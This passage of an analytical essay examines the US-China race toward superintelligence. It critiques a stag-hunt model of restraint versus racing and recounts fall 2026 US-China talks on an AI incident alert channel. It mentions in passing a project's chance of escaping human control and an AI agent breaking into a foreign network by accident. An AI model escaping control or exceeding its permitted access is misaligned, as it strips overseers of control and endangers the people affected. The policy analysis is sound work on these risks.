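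The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think rivals would notice the energy use, the supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, but that would give them more reason to attack.

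Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and that cooperation is achievable. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and the payoffs are 2 and 0 if only one holds back. Read in the usual way, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. Their argument requires the 2 to go to the state that races alone and the 0 to the one that holds back. With those payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine.

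Cooperation looks easy here because the payoffs treat being left behind as only slightly worse than a race. If the winner gained a decisive military advantage, being left behind would be a catastrophe. If the country that holds back alone gets −50 instead of 0, it needs to be about 86 percent confident that its rival will hold back too. Assuming that AI gives a decisive advantage therefore makes restraint dangerous as well as racing. Katzke and Futerman accept a version of this point. In one of their examples, the United States thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of escaping human control, but also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead.

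They think verification could provide the missing confidence, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is doubtful as long as the same kind of cluster can train either a chatbot or a war-planning system.

Whether AI would give a state a decisive advantage is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, in the collection from Perry World House, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right and leaders believe it, they have less reason to race or attack.

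### The talks of fall 2026

The United States and China looked for ways to reduce the danger in 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during economic talks in September. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House that month and agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

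On November 10, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that a new US-China dialogue on superintelligence would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was due to advance when the two presidents met in Shenzhen the next week. Bessent said he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). On November 17, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen began, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

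The channel could still be useful. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a prompt call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons but kept building missiles. Washington also kept competing while it talked, and its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the summit's last day.
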